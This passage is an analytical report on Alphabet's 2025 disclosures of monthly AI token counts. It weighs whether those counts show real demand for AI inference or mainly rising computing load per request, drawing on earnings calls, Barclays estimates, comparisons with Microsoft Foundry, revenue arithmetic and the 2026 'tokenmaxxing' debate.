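# Alphabet's 2025 monthly token counts as evidence of demand for AI inference

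## What Alphabet disclosed and what a token count includes

In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, published figures for the number of tokens its artificial intelligence (AI) models process each month. A token is the unit of data that a language model reads or writes, often a fragment of a word. The count was over 480 trillion in May, over 980 trillion in July and over 1,300 trillion in October. Analysts and journalists used these figures to judge how fast demand was growing for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. They also used them to judge whether Alphabet's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers, data centres and networking equipment) made sense. Critics replied that a token count measures computing load, which can rise without a matching rise in use, value or revenue.

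### How a request becomes a token count

Before Gemini, Google's family of AI models, processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* shows the question "What's the longest word in the English language?" split into eleven tokens: "What", the apostrophe, "s", the seven other words and the question mark.

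The same page records a complete exchange with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The question is "Why is the sky blue?", and five words plus a question mark make six input tokens, the tokens that the model reads. The answer takes 569 output tokens, the tokens that the model generates, or roughly 400 words. Before answering, the model also generated 1,132 reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working that the user mostly does not see. The total is therefore

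6 + 569 + 1,132 = 1,707 tokens.

About two thirds of the tokens in the exchange are reasoning. Google charges developers for all of the reasoning, even though its interface returns only a summary. Elsewhere on the Google Cloud page, a sample in another programming language uses the same question and the same model but lists no reasoning tokens and a total of 345. The two totals differ by a factor of five, though Google may have run the samples at different times or with different settings. Reasoning can also take up a larger share. In *Gemini API*, a third-party version of Google's tutorial notebook, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash receives 11 tokens and produces a visible reply of 47, but the reported total is 881. Reasoning almost certainly accounts for the other 823.

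Longer jobs add other kinds of token. LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, the documentation of a programming library that connects to Gemini, defines the total for a single request as the sum of input, output, reasoning, and whatever the model reads back from tools such as a web search. Input includes the developer's standing instructions and cached tokens, which Google stored earlier so that the model doesn't have to process them again.

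A conversation's token count grows faster than its text, because the model processes the earlier turns again each time it answers. Suppose a user asks ten questions of 100 tokens each and gets ten answers of 500 tokens each. The conversation contains 6,000 tokens of text. By the end of the tenth answer, the model has processed 28,000 tokens of input and generated 5,000 of output, for a total of 33,000, excluding any reasoning tokens.

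The mix of input and output also depends heavily on the task. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, ran a batch of 10,000 English-language television news broadcasts through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its report, *Gemini At Scale*, lists 416 million input tokens, 116 million output tokens and 125 million reasoning tokens. Input made up 63% of the total, compared with less than 0.5% for the question about the sky. The text averaged 2.76 characters per token rather than the usual four, so the number of words per token also varies with the material.

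### Images, audio and video

Gemini also converts other media into tokens, at rates that Google sets. An image up to 384 pixels on each side counts as 258 tokens. Google cuts larger images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels and counts each tile as 258 tokens. *Count tokens for Gemini models*, from Google's app development platform Firebase, adds that each page of a PDF counts as an image. Each second of audio counts as 32 tokens, and each second of video as 263.

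At that rate, a minute of video comes to 15,780 tokens, the equivalent of 9,500 to 12,600 words of English text. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Count tokens for Gemini*, a developer sends a video with a six-word request to describe it. The input is 16,822 tokens and the reply is 71.

Google chooses these rates and uses more than one. Its current guide also lists about 100 tokens a second for low-resolution video and about 300 for high-resolution video. At the high rate, a one-hour lecture comes to about 1.08 million tokens. In a newer mode, in which the model loads only the parts of a recording that it needs, the same lecture might take 108,000. A change in method can therefore change the count tenfold, even when the user asks the same question about the same lecture.

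### The three disclosures

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave the first figure on 20 May 2025 at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. He said Google was processing "over 480 trillion" tokens a month, which he described as 50 times more than a year earlier, when "we were processing 9.7 trillion tokens a month across our products and APIs" (Pichai, 2025, *Google I/O 2025*). An API, or application programming interface, lets outside developers call Google's models from their own software.

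The second count came on 23 July, in Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025). Pichai described the earlier 480 trillion as the monthly total "across our surfaces" and told investors that Google had since doubled it and was "now processing over 980 trillion monthly tokens". "Surfaces" is the company's word for the places where people use its AI, and Pichai gave Workspace, Google's office software, and the Chrome browser as examples. The change in wording from "products and APIs" to "surfaces" is probably not significant, since Pichai presented the two numbers as one series.

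Alphabet announced the third figure twice. On 9 October, the day of a Google Cloud event called Gemini at Work, Pichai (2025) wrote in *Gemini Enterprise* that "this summer, we reached a milestone of 1.3 quadrillion monthly tokens". On 29 October, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), he used the present tense ("We are now processing"), gave the number as "over 1.3 quadrillion" and described it as "more than 20x growth in a year".

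Over a 30-day month, 1.3 quadrillion tokens is about 500 million per second. Together AI, a company that offers AI computing and models, estimated the raw text of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, at about 100 trillion tokens. Google's models were processing about thirteen times that each month.

### Which months the figures measure

None of the three numbers clearly describes the month in which Alphabet first announced it. The first, announced in May, was for April, based on a chart that Google showed at I/O. *People use AI more than you think* (2025), which Nathan Lambert published in Interconnects the day after the keynote, gives approximate readings of that chart: 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024, 90 trillion in December, 160 trillion in February 2025, 300 trillion in March and just over 480 trillion in April.

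The total announced in July was for June. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* cites two people at Google for that date, the product manager Logan Kilpatrick and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Hassabis's post, as quoted in BeBeez's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says* (2025), called the total "more than double the amount from May". He probably meant the amount *announced* in May, in which case the doubling took two months, from April to June. Taken literally, his words would mean that the count hardly moved between April and May and then doubled in a single month.

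The figure disclosed in October is the hardest to match to a month. June already had its own figure of 980 trillion, so "this summer" could mean July, August or September. Alphabet gave no month on its 29 October call.

| Announced (2025) | Occasion | Monthly token count | Month measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | I/O conference | over 480 trillion | April |
| 23 July | Second-quarter call | over 980 trillion | June |
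| 9 October | Google Cloud event | 1.3 quadrillion | July, August or September |
| 29 October | Third-quarter call | over 1.3 quadrillion | not stated ("now") |

Growth rates can differ depending on whether they are calculated from the dates Google announced its token counts or the dates it measured them. *Is token consumption slowing down*, a post on an investor's blog, used the announcement dates and found that Google's monthly count rose by 250 trillion tokens a month between May and July but by only 107 trillion a month after that. The measurement dates give the same first figure, because April to June is also two months. The second figure depends on when Google reached 1.3 quadrillion, which is uncertain. The increase was about 107 trillion a month if Google reached that level in September, 160 trillion if in August, and 320 trillion if in July, which would be an acceleration. Percentage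 growth slowed in every case, from about 43% a month between April and June to 10%, 15% or 33% afterwards, depending on the month chosen.

The "20x" growth figure implies that the count for October 2024 was at most about 65 trillion tokens a month, a twentieth of 1.3 quadrillion (or a little more if "over 1.3 quadrillion" meant a larger number). This fits Lambert's readings of 9.7 trillion in April 2024 and 90 trillion in December, since steady percentage growth between them would give roughly 50 trillion in October. It would give only about 30 trillion in August, so Pichai could have claimed growth of more than 40 times if he had compared August with August. On the October call, he therefore probably compared autumn with autumn, while repeating a milestone that Google had already passed in the summer. This inference assumes smooth growth through 2024, which nobody outside Google can confirm.

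### What Alphabet did not disclose

All of these statements give a single total. Google's own systems report input, output, reasoning and cached tokens separately for every request that a developer makes, so the company presumably could have published at least some of the split. It left out the following:

- The share of each product. Search, the Gemini app, Workspace and outside developers all feed the total. On the October call Alphabet gave two partial figures, both for customers: API tokens, those that customers process by calling Google's models directly, ran at seven billion a minute, and nearly 150 Google Cloud customers had each processed about one trillion tokens over the previous 12 months. It is also unclear how Google counts an answer that it shows to many people. Lambert suspects that one AI Overview, the generated summary above some search results, serves thousands of users.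 If so, the count could understate how many people Google's AI reaches.
- Input against output. The two differ in cost and in price, so the same total could represent quite different amounts of computing and of potential revenue.
- Reasoning tokens. In the examples above they range from none of the total to more than nine tenths of it.
- Cached tokens. Google's count for a single request includes them within the input. Whether the monthly total does the same is unknown, and it matters most for long conversations and for documents that many requests share.
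- Images, audio and video. Lambert took the I/O chart to cover every medium. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* considered that likely, and pointed out that Google gives no breakdown. Generated video is probably a small part. By October users had made over 230 million clips with Veo 3, Google's video model, and if every clip had lasted a full minute and Google had counted it at the rate for video input, all of them together would come to less than 0.3% of one month's total. Video that the models *read* could weigh far more: about 14 million hours of it a month would make up 1%.
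- Google's internal use. Pichai's October post describes AI at work inside the company in operations, coding, marketing and supply chains, and puts the AI-generated share of new code at nearly half. Tokens from that work may or may not be in the count. The phrase "across our products and APIs" suggests customers, but an engineer at Google who uses Gemini is also using a Google product.
- Other companies' models. Alphabet limits its API figure to "first party models", meaning its own. It attached no such limit to the monthly token count.

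## The case that the token counts show real demand

A search engine can look up a stored page, but a language model has to compute its answer when someone asks for it. Nearly every token in Alphabet's count therefore represents work that a chip did that month. The argument for real demand is that if Alphabet is already short of machines and its token count doubles in two months, as it did between April and June 2025, it needs more machines. This holds whatever caused the increase, because a longer answer to the same question occupies a server just as a new user's question does.

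Better software and newer chips can absorb some of the growth in tokens. Microsoft (2025) told investors in July 2025 that software improvements alone let the same chips produce 90% more tokens than a year earlier for its most heavily used family of models. Google's count rose about fiftyfold in the year to April, so with the same gain it would still have needed about 26 times as much inference hardware as a year earlier. The actual increase in hardware was probably much smaller, because Google also had newer chips and could move work to smaller models. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, told staff that computing capacity had to double every six months to meet demand, according to AllMind's *Google must double AI compute every 6 months to meet demand*, a summary of a news report. That is a fourfold increase each year, which is steep but far below the growth in tokens.

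Several companies reported a shortage of computing capacity. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said in July that she expected a "tight demand-supply environment going into 2026", and in October she said of the Cloud business, "We have more demand than we have supply." Microsoft also reported in July that demand exceeded supply. In November Colette Kress, finance chief of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that "the clouds are sold out" and that customers were fully using even its older chips. NVIDIA's statement is weaker evidence because it sells the chips. Alphabet's and Microsoft's statements are more credible because they lose sales when they run short, though a shortage also helps them justify heavy spending. The shortage seems to have lasted. The following May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?*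 (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

Other measures of use also rose. The Gemini app grew from over 450 million monthly users in July to over 650 million in October, and its users made three times as many queries in the third quarter as in the second. At least some of the extra tokens therefore came from people asking more questions.

### Barclays' estimate of the source and the cost

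The British bank Barclays made an early attempt to convert the first token count into a dollar amount. Its research note of 16 June, *Unpacking the AI Tokens Processed at Google* (2025), addressed investors' worries that Google was losing users to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and that AI was making Search expensive to run. Investing.com described the bank's reasoning in *Is Google really losing share to ChatGPT?* (2025).

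Barclays thought the token growth came mainly from AI Overviews, and partly from outside developers and features such as Lens, which lets people search with a photograph. This is plausible, since Google adds AI Overviews to searches that people make anyway. By July, AI Overviews had over 2 billion monthly users, more than four times as many as the Gemini app.

The bank then estimated that Google spent about $750 million on inference in the first quarter of 2025. Google doesn't publish this cost, so the number is an outsider's estimate. Barclays put it at 1.6% of Alphabet's cost of sales and operating expenses. That percentage implies total costs of about $47 billion, so the bank probably left out traffic acquisition costs, the payments that Google makes to partners who send it searches or carry its advertisements. (In the next quarter Alphabet's costs were $65 billion with those payments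 and $50 billion without them.)

Four quarters at $750 million come to $3 billion, which Barclays calculated as 1.4% of Search revenue for 2025. Other products used some of the tokens, so it put the cost of AI in Search at roughly 1% of Search revenue. Search's core costs, excluding traffic acquisition, were about 18% of its revenue. Barclays concluded that AI was putting only slight pressure on profit margins, and it saw no effect yet on Alphabet's overall operating margin. It expected volumes to keep rising as Google released more products and as people began to use agents, AI systems that carry out more complex tasks.

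The estimate also implies a cost per token. If no month between January and March exceeded April's 480 trillion, the quarter's total was at most three times as much, or 1,440 trillion, and the cost was at least

$750 million ÷ 1,440 trillion tokens ≈ $0.52 per million tokens.

The actual total was probably well under that upper limit. Adding Lambert's chart readings for February and March to a guess of 120 trillion for January gives roughly 580 trillion tokens for the quarter, which implies a cost of about $1.29 per million.

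Barclays also estimated that computing equipment made up over half of Alphabet's capital expenditure, and that the share was rising. This is consistent with Alphabet's own breakdown, in which servers accounted for about two thirds of second-quarter spending on technical infrastructure. But half of the $75 billion that Alphabet then planned to spend in 2025 is $37.5 billion, more than twelve times Barclays' estimate of the annual cost of inference. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because servers last for years and Alphabet also buys them to train models and to rent to customers. Still, the volume of tokens in early 2025 could not by itself justify spending on that scale, so the case depends on growth. At $0.52 to $1.29 per million tokens, processing the later count of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month would cost $8 billion to $20 billion a year. That range is too high if the cost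 per token fell during 2025, as it probably did. Microsoft said in April that its cost per token had more than halved.

### Comparisons with Microsoft and OpenAI

Barclays estimated that Google was processing five to six times as many tokens as Microsoft. On 30 April 2025, Microsoft (2025) told investors that it had processed over 100 trillion tokens between January and March, five times as many as a year earlier, including 50 trillion in March. Google's figure for April is nearly ten times Microsoft's for March, but Barclays probably compared the whole first quarter, since the estimate of 580 trillion tokens for Google in that quarter gives a ratio of 5.8.

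Barclays' explanation for the gap is less convincing. The bank reasoned that Search is about six times the size of ChatGPT, which is two to four times the size of Gemini. This treats Microsoft's tokens as a stand-in for ChatGPT's, presumably because OpenAI is a large customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. But Microsoft gave its number while discussing Foundry, a platform on which other companies build AI applications. On 30 July, six weeks after Barclays' note, Microsoft described its annual count as covering "narrowly" the tokens "served by Foundry APIs". That excludes Microsoft's own Copilot assistants and almost certainly ChatGPT, whereas Google's count includes Search, the Gemini app and everything else. The similarity between the ratio of Google's tokens to Microsoft's and the ratio of Search to ChatGPT is therefore probably a coincidence.

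In September, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported a much larger gap. *Beyond a Trillion* (Tunguz, 2025) listed Google at 32.7 trillion tokens a day and Foundry at 0.057 trillion, a 574-fold difference. Tunguz gave Foundry's volume as about 1.7 trillion tokens a month, but Microsoft's figure of 50 trillion for March works out at about 1.7 trillion a day, so he appears to have converted from months to days twice. With the corrected figure, Google processed about 20 times as many tokens as Foundry. The error also affects his conclusion that agents account for less than 1% of AI inference on Azure. He assumed that Azure as a whole processes about as many tokens as Google, and on that assumption the corrected share is about 5%.

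He had no token count for OpenAI. He assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, process 5 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and he wrote in a footnote that the estimates came "from thin air".

Google's count of API tokens is the closest match to Microsoft's figure, since both cover developers and exclude the companies' own consumer products. In October, Alphabet gave a rate of seven billion API tokens a minute, which is about 300 trillion a month. Microsoft reported on its July call a total of over 500 trillion tokens for the 12 months to June. If no earlier quarter in that year exceeded the 100 trillion of January to March, Foundry processed roughly 200 trillion or more between April and June, about 67 trillion a month.

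| Google | Microsoft (Foundry) | Google's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All products, April 2025: 480 trillion | March: 50 trillion | 9.6 |
| All products, January to March: about 580 trillion | January to March: 100 trillion | 5.8 |
| All products, June: 980 trillion | March: 50 trillion | 19.6 |
| API tokens, October: about 300 trillion a month | April to June: about 67 trillion a month or more | 4.5 at most |

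Even the last row compares different months, and Foundry probably grew further before October. Foundry also offers models from many developers, while Google's API figure covers only Google's own models. The two companies' tokenizers may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

Microsoft's growth matters more as evidence of demand than the size of Google's lead. On the assumption above, Foundry's volume at least doubled from one quarter to the next, and it came from businesses that chose to build on the platform. Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, appear whether or not users want them.

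### Investors and the press

Some analysts were using tokens to forecast spending on hardware before Google published its first count. In April 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of NVIDIA's revenue for fiscal 2027 from $230.9 billion to $255.5 billion, and GuruFocus' *Nvidia Shares Climb After Morgan Stanley Hikes 2027 Forecast* attributed the bank's optimism to a spike in token generation. A few days later Tunguz, in *We processed over 100t tokens this quarter, up 5x year over year*, wrote that Microsoft's count removed any doubt about the "insatiable demand for AI". In the same post he tried to convert the tokens into revenue. His estimate of AI's share of Azure's revenue ranged from 2% to 22%, depending on which models he assumed customers were using, so even an exact token count leaves a wide range of possible sales.

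Eight days after Google's I/O conference, Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were seeing a "step function leap in token generation". She cited Microsoft's 100 trillion tokens as evidence but did not mention Google's 480 trillion. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, attributed the surge to reasoning models, which he said use hundreds to thousands of times more tokens per task than models that answer at once. A chipmaker benefits whether users bring more tasks or each task takes more tokens, because both require more computation.

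In August, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress went further, saying that $3 million spent on its equipment could generate $30 million in "token revenue". That return depends on someone buying the tokens. If Barclays was right about AI Overviews, most of Google's tokens go to people who pay nothing for them, and Google earns money from the ads shown alongside.

Fund managers linked token growth to capital expenditure. The day after NVIDIA's May call, Janus Henderson's *Are NVIDIA investors missing the woods for the trees?* (2025) argued that surging token generation made the case for huge AI spending more credible. On 30 October, the day after Alphabet announced its last count of the year, UBS's *Tech earnings point to sustained AI demand* cited "surging consumption of AI tokens" across the industry as a reason to expect strong demand for chips. UBS also told clients who held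 few AI shares to buy more.

Gizmodo's article on the July results, *Google's AI Master Plan in One Number*, made the same connection. It called the reason for Alphabet's $85 billion budget "simple" and said demand for AI was growing at an almost incomprehensible rate, citing the rise from 480 to 980 trillion tokens as evidence. But its next paragraph quoted Ashkenazi giving a different reason.

### Alphabet's own reasons for spending more

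Alphabet raised its 2025 capital expenditure plan twice in the months when it was publishing token counts. On 23 July, it raised the plan from $75 billion to $85 billion. Ashkenazi attributed the increase to more servers, the timing of their delivery and faster construction of data centres, "primarily to meet Cloud customer demand". As evidence of that demand, she cited Cloud's revenue growth and its $106 billion backlog of contracted revenue that Google had not yet recognised. In her closing remarks, she said that AI efforts had great momentum "as demonstrated by the increase in cumulative tokens processed", but she did not connect the tokens to the capital expenditure plan.

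On 29 October Alphabet raised its spending plan again, to between $91 billion and $93 billion. Ashkenazi cited demand from Cloud customers and "growth opportunities" across the company, which could include Search. An analyst asked her on the same call what early signs gave her confidence that the spending would pay off. She named Cloud's AI revenue, the customers Google could not yet serve, and improvements to Search, advertising and YouTube's recommendations, but she didn't mention tokens. Most of the new money also could not have relieved the shortage in 2025, since Pichai had told investors in July that the extra investment would take effect only in future years.

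Commentators who used the token count to explain the budget were therefore making a connection that Alphabet had not made. Cloud customers account for some of the tokens. In October, the 300 trillion API tokens a month were about 23% of the total. But if most of the rest came from Search, as Barclays thought, the count mainly tracked Search, not the cloud business that Alphabet gave as its chief reason for building. Cloud customers also rent Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to run their own models. In October Pichai welcomed Anthropic's plan to use up to one million of them. If the monthly count leaves out other companies' models, a customer like Anthropic could fill a data centre without adding to the count.

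## The case that the token counts overstate demand

Critics doubt that the token counts show how much people want AI, though they accept that Google's servers processed the tokens Alphabet reported. In October 2025 The Decoder, an AI news site, called the figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month "mostly window dressing" and argued that it reflected computing effort more than use or practical value.

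### More tokens per request

The Decoder attributed the growth mainly to Google's move to reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It cited an analysis in which that model used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor and cost up to 150 times as much on reasoning tasks.

The analysis came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and The Decoder had covered it earlier in *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks*. A chart in that article shows that running the company's Intelligence Index, a fixed set of tests, cost $445 with Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and $3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cost rose about 150-fold because the newer model used 17 times as many tokens and was priced at $3.50 per million output tokens instead of $0.40. The 17-fold and 150-fold increases therefore describe a benchmark run with reasoning switched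 on, not ordinary requests.

The number of tokens used per ordinary request probably grew by less. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusts how much reasoning it does to suit the prompt, and BGR's *Gemini 2.5 Flash is Google's cheapest thinking AI* lists translating a word and counting Canada's provinces among the tasks that need little. Developers can also turn reasoning off, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash*. It is off by default in the cheaper Flash-Lite model, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5*.

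Still, a few heavy requests can move a total a long way. Suppose people make 100 requests a month and each takes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 100,000. The next month they again make 100 requests, but 11 of them go to a reasoning model and take 17,000 tokens each:

89 × 1,000 + 11 × 17,000 = 276,000 tokens.

The total has grown 2.8-fold with no extra requests. Google's count grew 2.7-fold between April 2025 and the figure announced in October. But the result depends heavily on how many times more tokens a request uses with reasoning. The question about the blue sky took 1,707 tokens with reasoning and would have taken 575 without it, a ratio of about three. At that ratio, 87 of the 100 requests would have to switch to produce 2.7-fold growth. The Decoder's explanation could be right for those months, but only Google knows the ratio for its ordinary traffic.

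The explanation accounts for less of the growth over a longer period. Google's count rose about 134-fold from April 2024 to the October announcement. Even if every request used 17 times as many tokens by the end, the number of requests would still have risen about eightfold.

Some of the best public data on real traffic comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average request grew from about 1,500 input tokens to over 6,000, and from about 150 output tokens (including reasoning) to 400. Tokens per request roughly quadrupled, and longer inputs accounted for about 95% of the increase. Most of the extra input came from programming, where requests often exceed 20,000 tokens.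 Other kinds of request changed little in length.

This supports the critics' general point but not their explanation, because reasoning added little to the total on OpenRouter. Reasoning models went from a negligible share of its tokens in early 2025 to more than half, but that share includes their input tokens. OpenRouter's customers also do far more programming than Google Search users, so Google's traffic may have changed differently.

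Newer Google models have not consistently used more or fewer tokens than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that, on its index, Gemini 3 Flash used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite finished tasks in nearly half the time its predecessor took, partly because it used tokens more efficiently.

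The best reply to the critics is that Google needs servers to generate reasoning tokens too, and that these tokens may be worth more to the user. Google says that reasoning makes answers to complex problems more accurate, and some customers have paid for it. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Flash, a million output tokens cost developers $0.60 with reasoning off and $3.50 with it on. A developer who left it on at nearly six times the price presumably found it useful. Use of Google's free products doesn't provide the same evidence, because Google decides how much reasoning those users get.

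### AI answers in products that people already use

Google can also raise its count by adding AI to a product that already has billions of users, even if they ask no new questions and pay nothing. Suppose each search summary uses 5,000 input tokens from web pages and 200 output tokens. If Google generated one for a billion searches a day, the summaries would add 156 trillion tokens a month, about a third of the count for April 2025.

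AI Overviews work roughly this way. By May 2026 they had over 2.5 billion monthly users. In *Google's I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt*, Oreskovic and Goldman (2026) took this as a sign of how far Google can spread AI through its existing products. The figure presumably counts anyone who sees a summary as a user.

The total may also include Google's internal use, as *Is token consumption slowing down* assumes. Pichai (2026) gave the first indication of the scale of that use in *I/O 2026*, where he said Google's internal AI tools for developers were processing over three trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. Three trillion a day is about 90 trillion a month, or 3% of the monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion he announced in the same speech.

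Alphabet responds that people are using its products more. In October 2025 it told investors that growth in search queries had sped up, largely because of AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational form of Search. AI Mode had over 75 million daily users, and its queries in the United States had doubled during the quarter. People would be unlikely to search more if they found the AI answers useless. But Alphabet did not give the growth rate for queries or explain how it isolated the effect of AI. A user who rephrases a question after a poor answer also adds a query.

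The Gemini app provides better evidence, because people have to choose to open it. Its queries tripled in the third quarter of 2025, outpacing the growth in Google's total token count. In the year to May 2026, the app's daily requests rose more than sevenfold, in line with the total token count, while its monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million. The average user was therefore making about three times as many requests. Alphabet does not publish the app's own token count, so tokens per request could have risen there too, but people did use the app more.

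### What a trillion tokens earns

Alphabet said that nearly 150 Cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens in 12 months, which critics could use to estimate revenue. The Decoder's *Google leans on token metrics, not revenue* started with Google's highest rate, $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If customers paid that rate for every token, each would pay $15 million for a trillion tokens, and all 150 together would pay $2.25 billion, or 3.8% of the $60 billion in revenue that the site expected for Google Cloud in 2025.

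The Decoder thought $2.5 million to $4.5 million per customer more realistic, because customers also pay for cheaper input tokens, use cheaper models and get discounts for cached text. It put the total at $450 million to $600 million, or 0.75% to 1% of Cloud revenue. Multiplying its per-customer range by 150 customers gives $375 million to $675 million, or 0.6% to 1.1%, so the arithmetic error hardly affects the conclusion.

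The $15 million ceiling is impossibly high. Google charged $15 per million output tokens only when the prompt was longer than 200,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives you speed when you need it*, so any request at that price also included a lot of input at $2.50 per million. For shorter prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *All Models* lists $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table applies these prices to two real mixes of tokens: the GDELT Project's news broadcasts, with 63% input, and the average OpenRouter request, with about 94%.

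| Assumption | Per customer | 150 customers | Share of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder's ceiling | $15 million | $2.25 billion | 3.8% |
| The Decoder's likelier range | $2.5–4.5 million | $375–675 million | 0.6–1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GDELT mix | $4.5 million | $669 million | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenRouter mix | $1.8 million | $270 million | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GDELT mix | $1.1 million | $166 million | 0.3% |
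| Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenRouter mix | $0.4 million | $66 million | 0.1% |

The Decoder's range is reasonable and perhaps generous for exactly one trillion tokens, but the calculation leaves out most of the tokens that customers process. At October's rate, Google's customers processed 150 trillion API tokens in 15 days. The rate was presumably lower earlier in the year, but customers still processed far more than the calculation counts. One trillion was also almost certainly a minimum, since 150 companies are very unlikely to have all processed the same number, and in 2026 Pichai counted customers that had each processed "more than one trillion".

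Under the table's four combinations of model and mix, all of the API tokens together would bring in $0.4 billion to $4.1 billion a quarter at October's rate and list prices. That is 3% to 27% of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue of $15.2 billion. Discounts and free use would lower these figures. Even so, The Decoder was wrong to treat the 150 customers' spending as the revenue that has to justify Google's AI expansion.

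Alphabet told investors on the October call that its enterprise AI products were "generating billions in quarterly revenue". "Billions" implies at least $2 billion, or 13% of Cloud's revenue that quarter. This is consistent with The Decoder's estimate for the 150 customers, because enterprise AI also includes infrastructure, such as rented chips. Pichai gave a more relevant figure when he said that revenue from products built on Google's generative models had more than tripled in a year, but he gave no dollar amount.

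The critics' narrower claim, that nobody can work out revenue from a token count alone, holds up well. For the same number of tokens, revenue differs by a factor of ten across the four combinations in the table. Most of October's monthly count also came from tokens processed outside the customer API, which have no price.

### The energy comparison

The Decoder also set the token count beside Google's estimate that a typical text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. It argued that the small per-prompt figure hid the scale shown by the token count.

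The estimate comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They ranked the models behind the app by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the median prompt in May 2025. They chose the median because a few prompts, including some with very high token counts, use disproportionate energy and would raise the mean. The figure covers only text prompts in one app and excludes video and training. It therefore cannot be scaled up to a total for Google, and it is compatible with a rapidly rising token count. Elsworth and colleagues also found that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

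Total electricity use weakens The Decoder's claim that the token count tracks computing load, though The Decoder was right that a low figure per prompt does not make the total small. According to S&P Global (2026), Google's data centres used 38.4% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while the monthly token count in October was more than 20 times that of a year earlier. Data centres do much besides running AI models, but their electricity use would have grown far more if energy use per token had stayed the same.

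### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026 a related argument began over "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible, often to look productive. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief traces the controversy to a *New York Times* report in March about an OpenAI engineer who processed 210 billion tokens in a week. Meta had an internal leaderboard that ranked its 85,000 employees by token use and gave top users titles such as "Token Legend". A Microsoft software engineer admitted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* to inflating token use for fear of seeming to use too little AI.

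By July many employers were worried about their token bills. In ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, which comes to $4 million a month. In October Amazon told its engineers to stop chasing token counts, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Finds 'Tokenmaxxing' Lacks Productivity Gains* (2026).

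Pichai acknowledged the problem when he announced the 3.2 quadrillion figure at I/O in May 2026. He joked that some people might call it tokenmaxxing and said "there's probably some truth to it", according to the news story *It's Official*. He added that the number still showed something important about Google's products and the developers who build on them. Google's edited transcript omits the joke and calls tokens "another great proxy" for the scale of adoption.

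In the same speech, Pichai said many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year, and offered the new Gemini 3.5 Flash as a way to save money. Heath (2026), in *Google gets ready for the tokenmaxxing hangover*, concluded that Google was preparing for customers to look for cheaper options as they realised how much of their spending was wasteful.

Tokenmaxxing probably explains little of the 2025 counts, because it became a widespread concern only in 2026 and mainly involves software developers. Even in May 2026, API tokens made up only about a quarter of Google's total, and Google's internal developer tools accounted for at most another 3%.

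Unlike the free summaries in Search, the tokens that employees waste raise revenue along with the count, because their companies pay for them. This lasts only until customers decide to economise. Some are now looking for software that sends easy requests to cheaper models, which would cut their spending even if they processed just as many tokens.

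## Where the two sides disagree and what later figures show

The two sides disagree about who used the tokens, whether growth in token use was slowing, how much hardware was required to process the tokens, and how much revenue they generated. Alphabet's announcements over the following year partly resolve each question.

### Whose tokens were they?

Tokens that customers pay for are better evidence of demand than tokens in summaries that Google adds to searches unasked. The closest figure Alphabet publishes to a count of paid tokens is its API volume. The October 2025 API rate of 7 billion tokens a minute comes to 302 trillion over a 30-day month, or 23% of the 1.3 quadrillion monthly total. The true share may have been slightly lower, because Google had reached 1.3 quadrillion by the summer and had probably passed it by late October.

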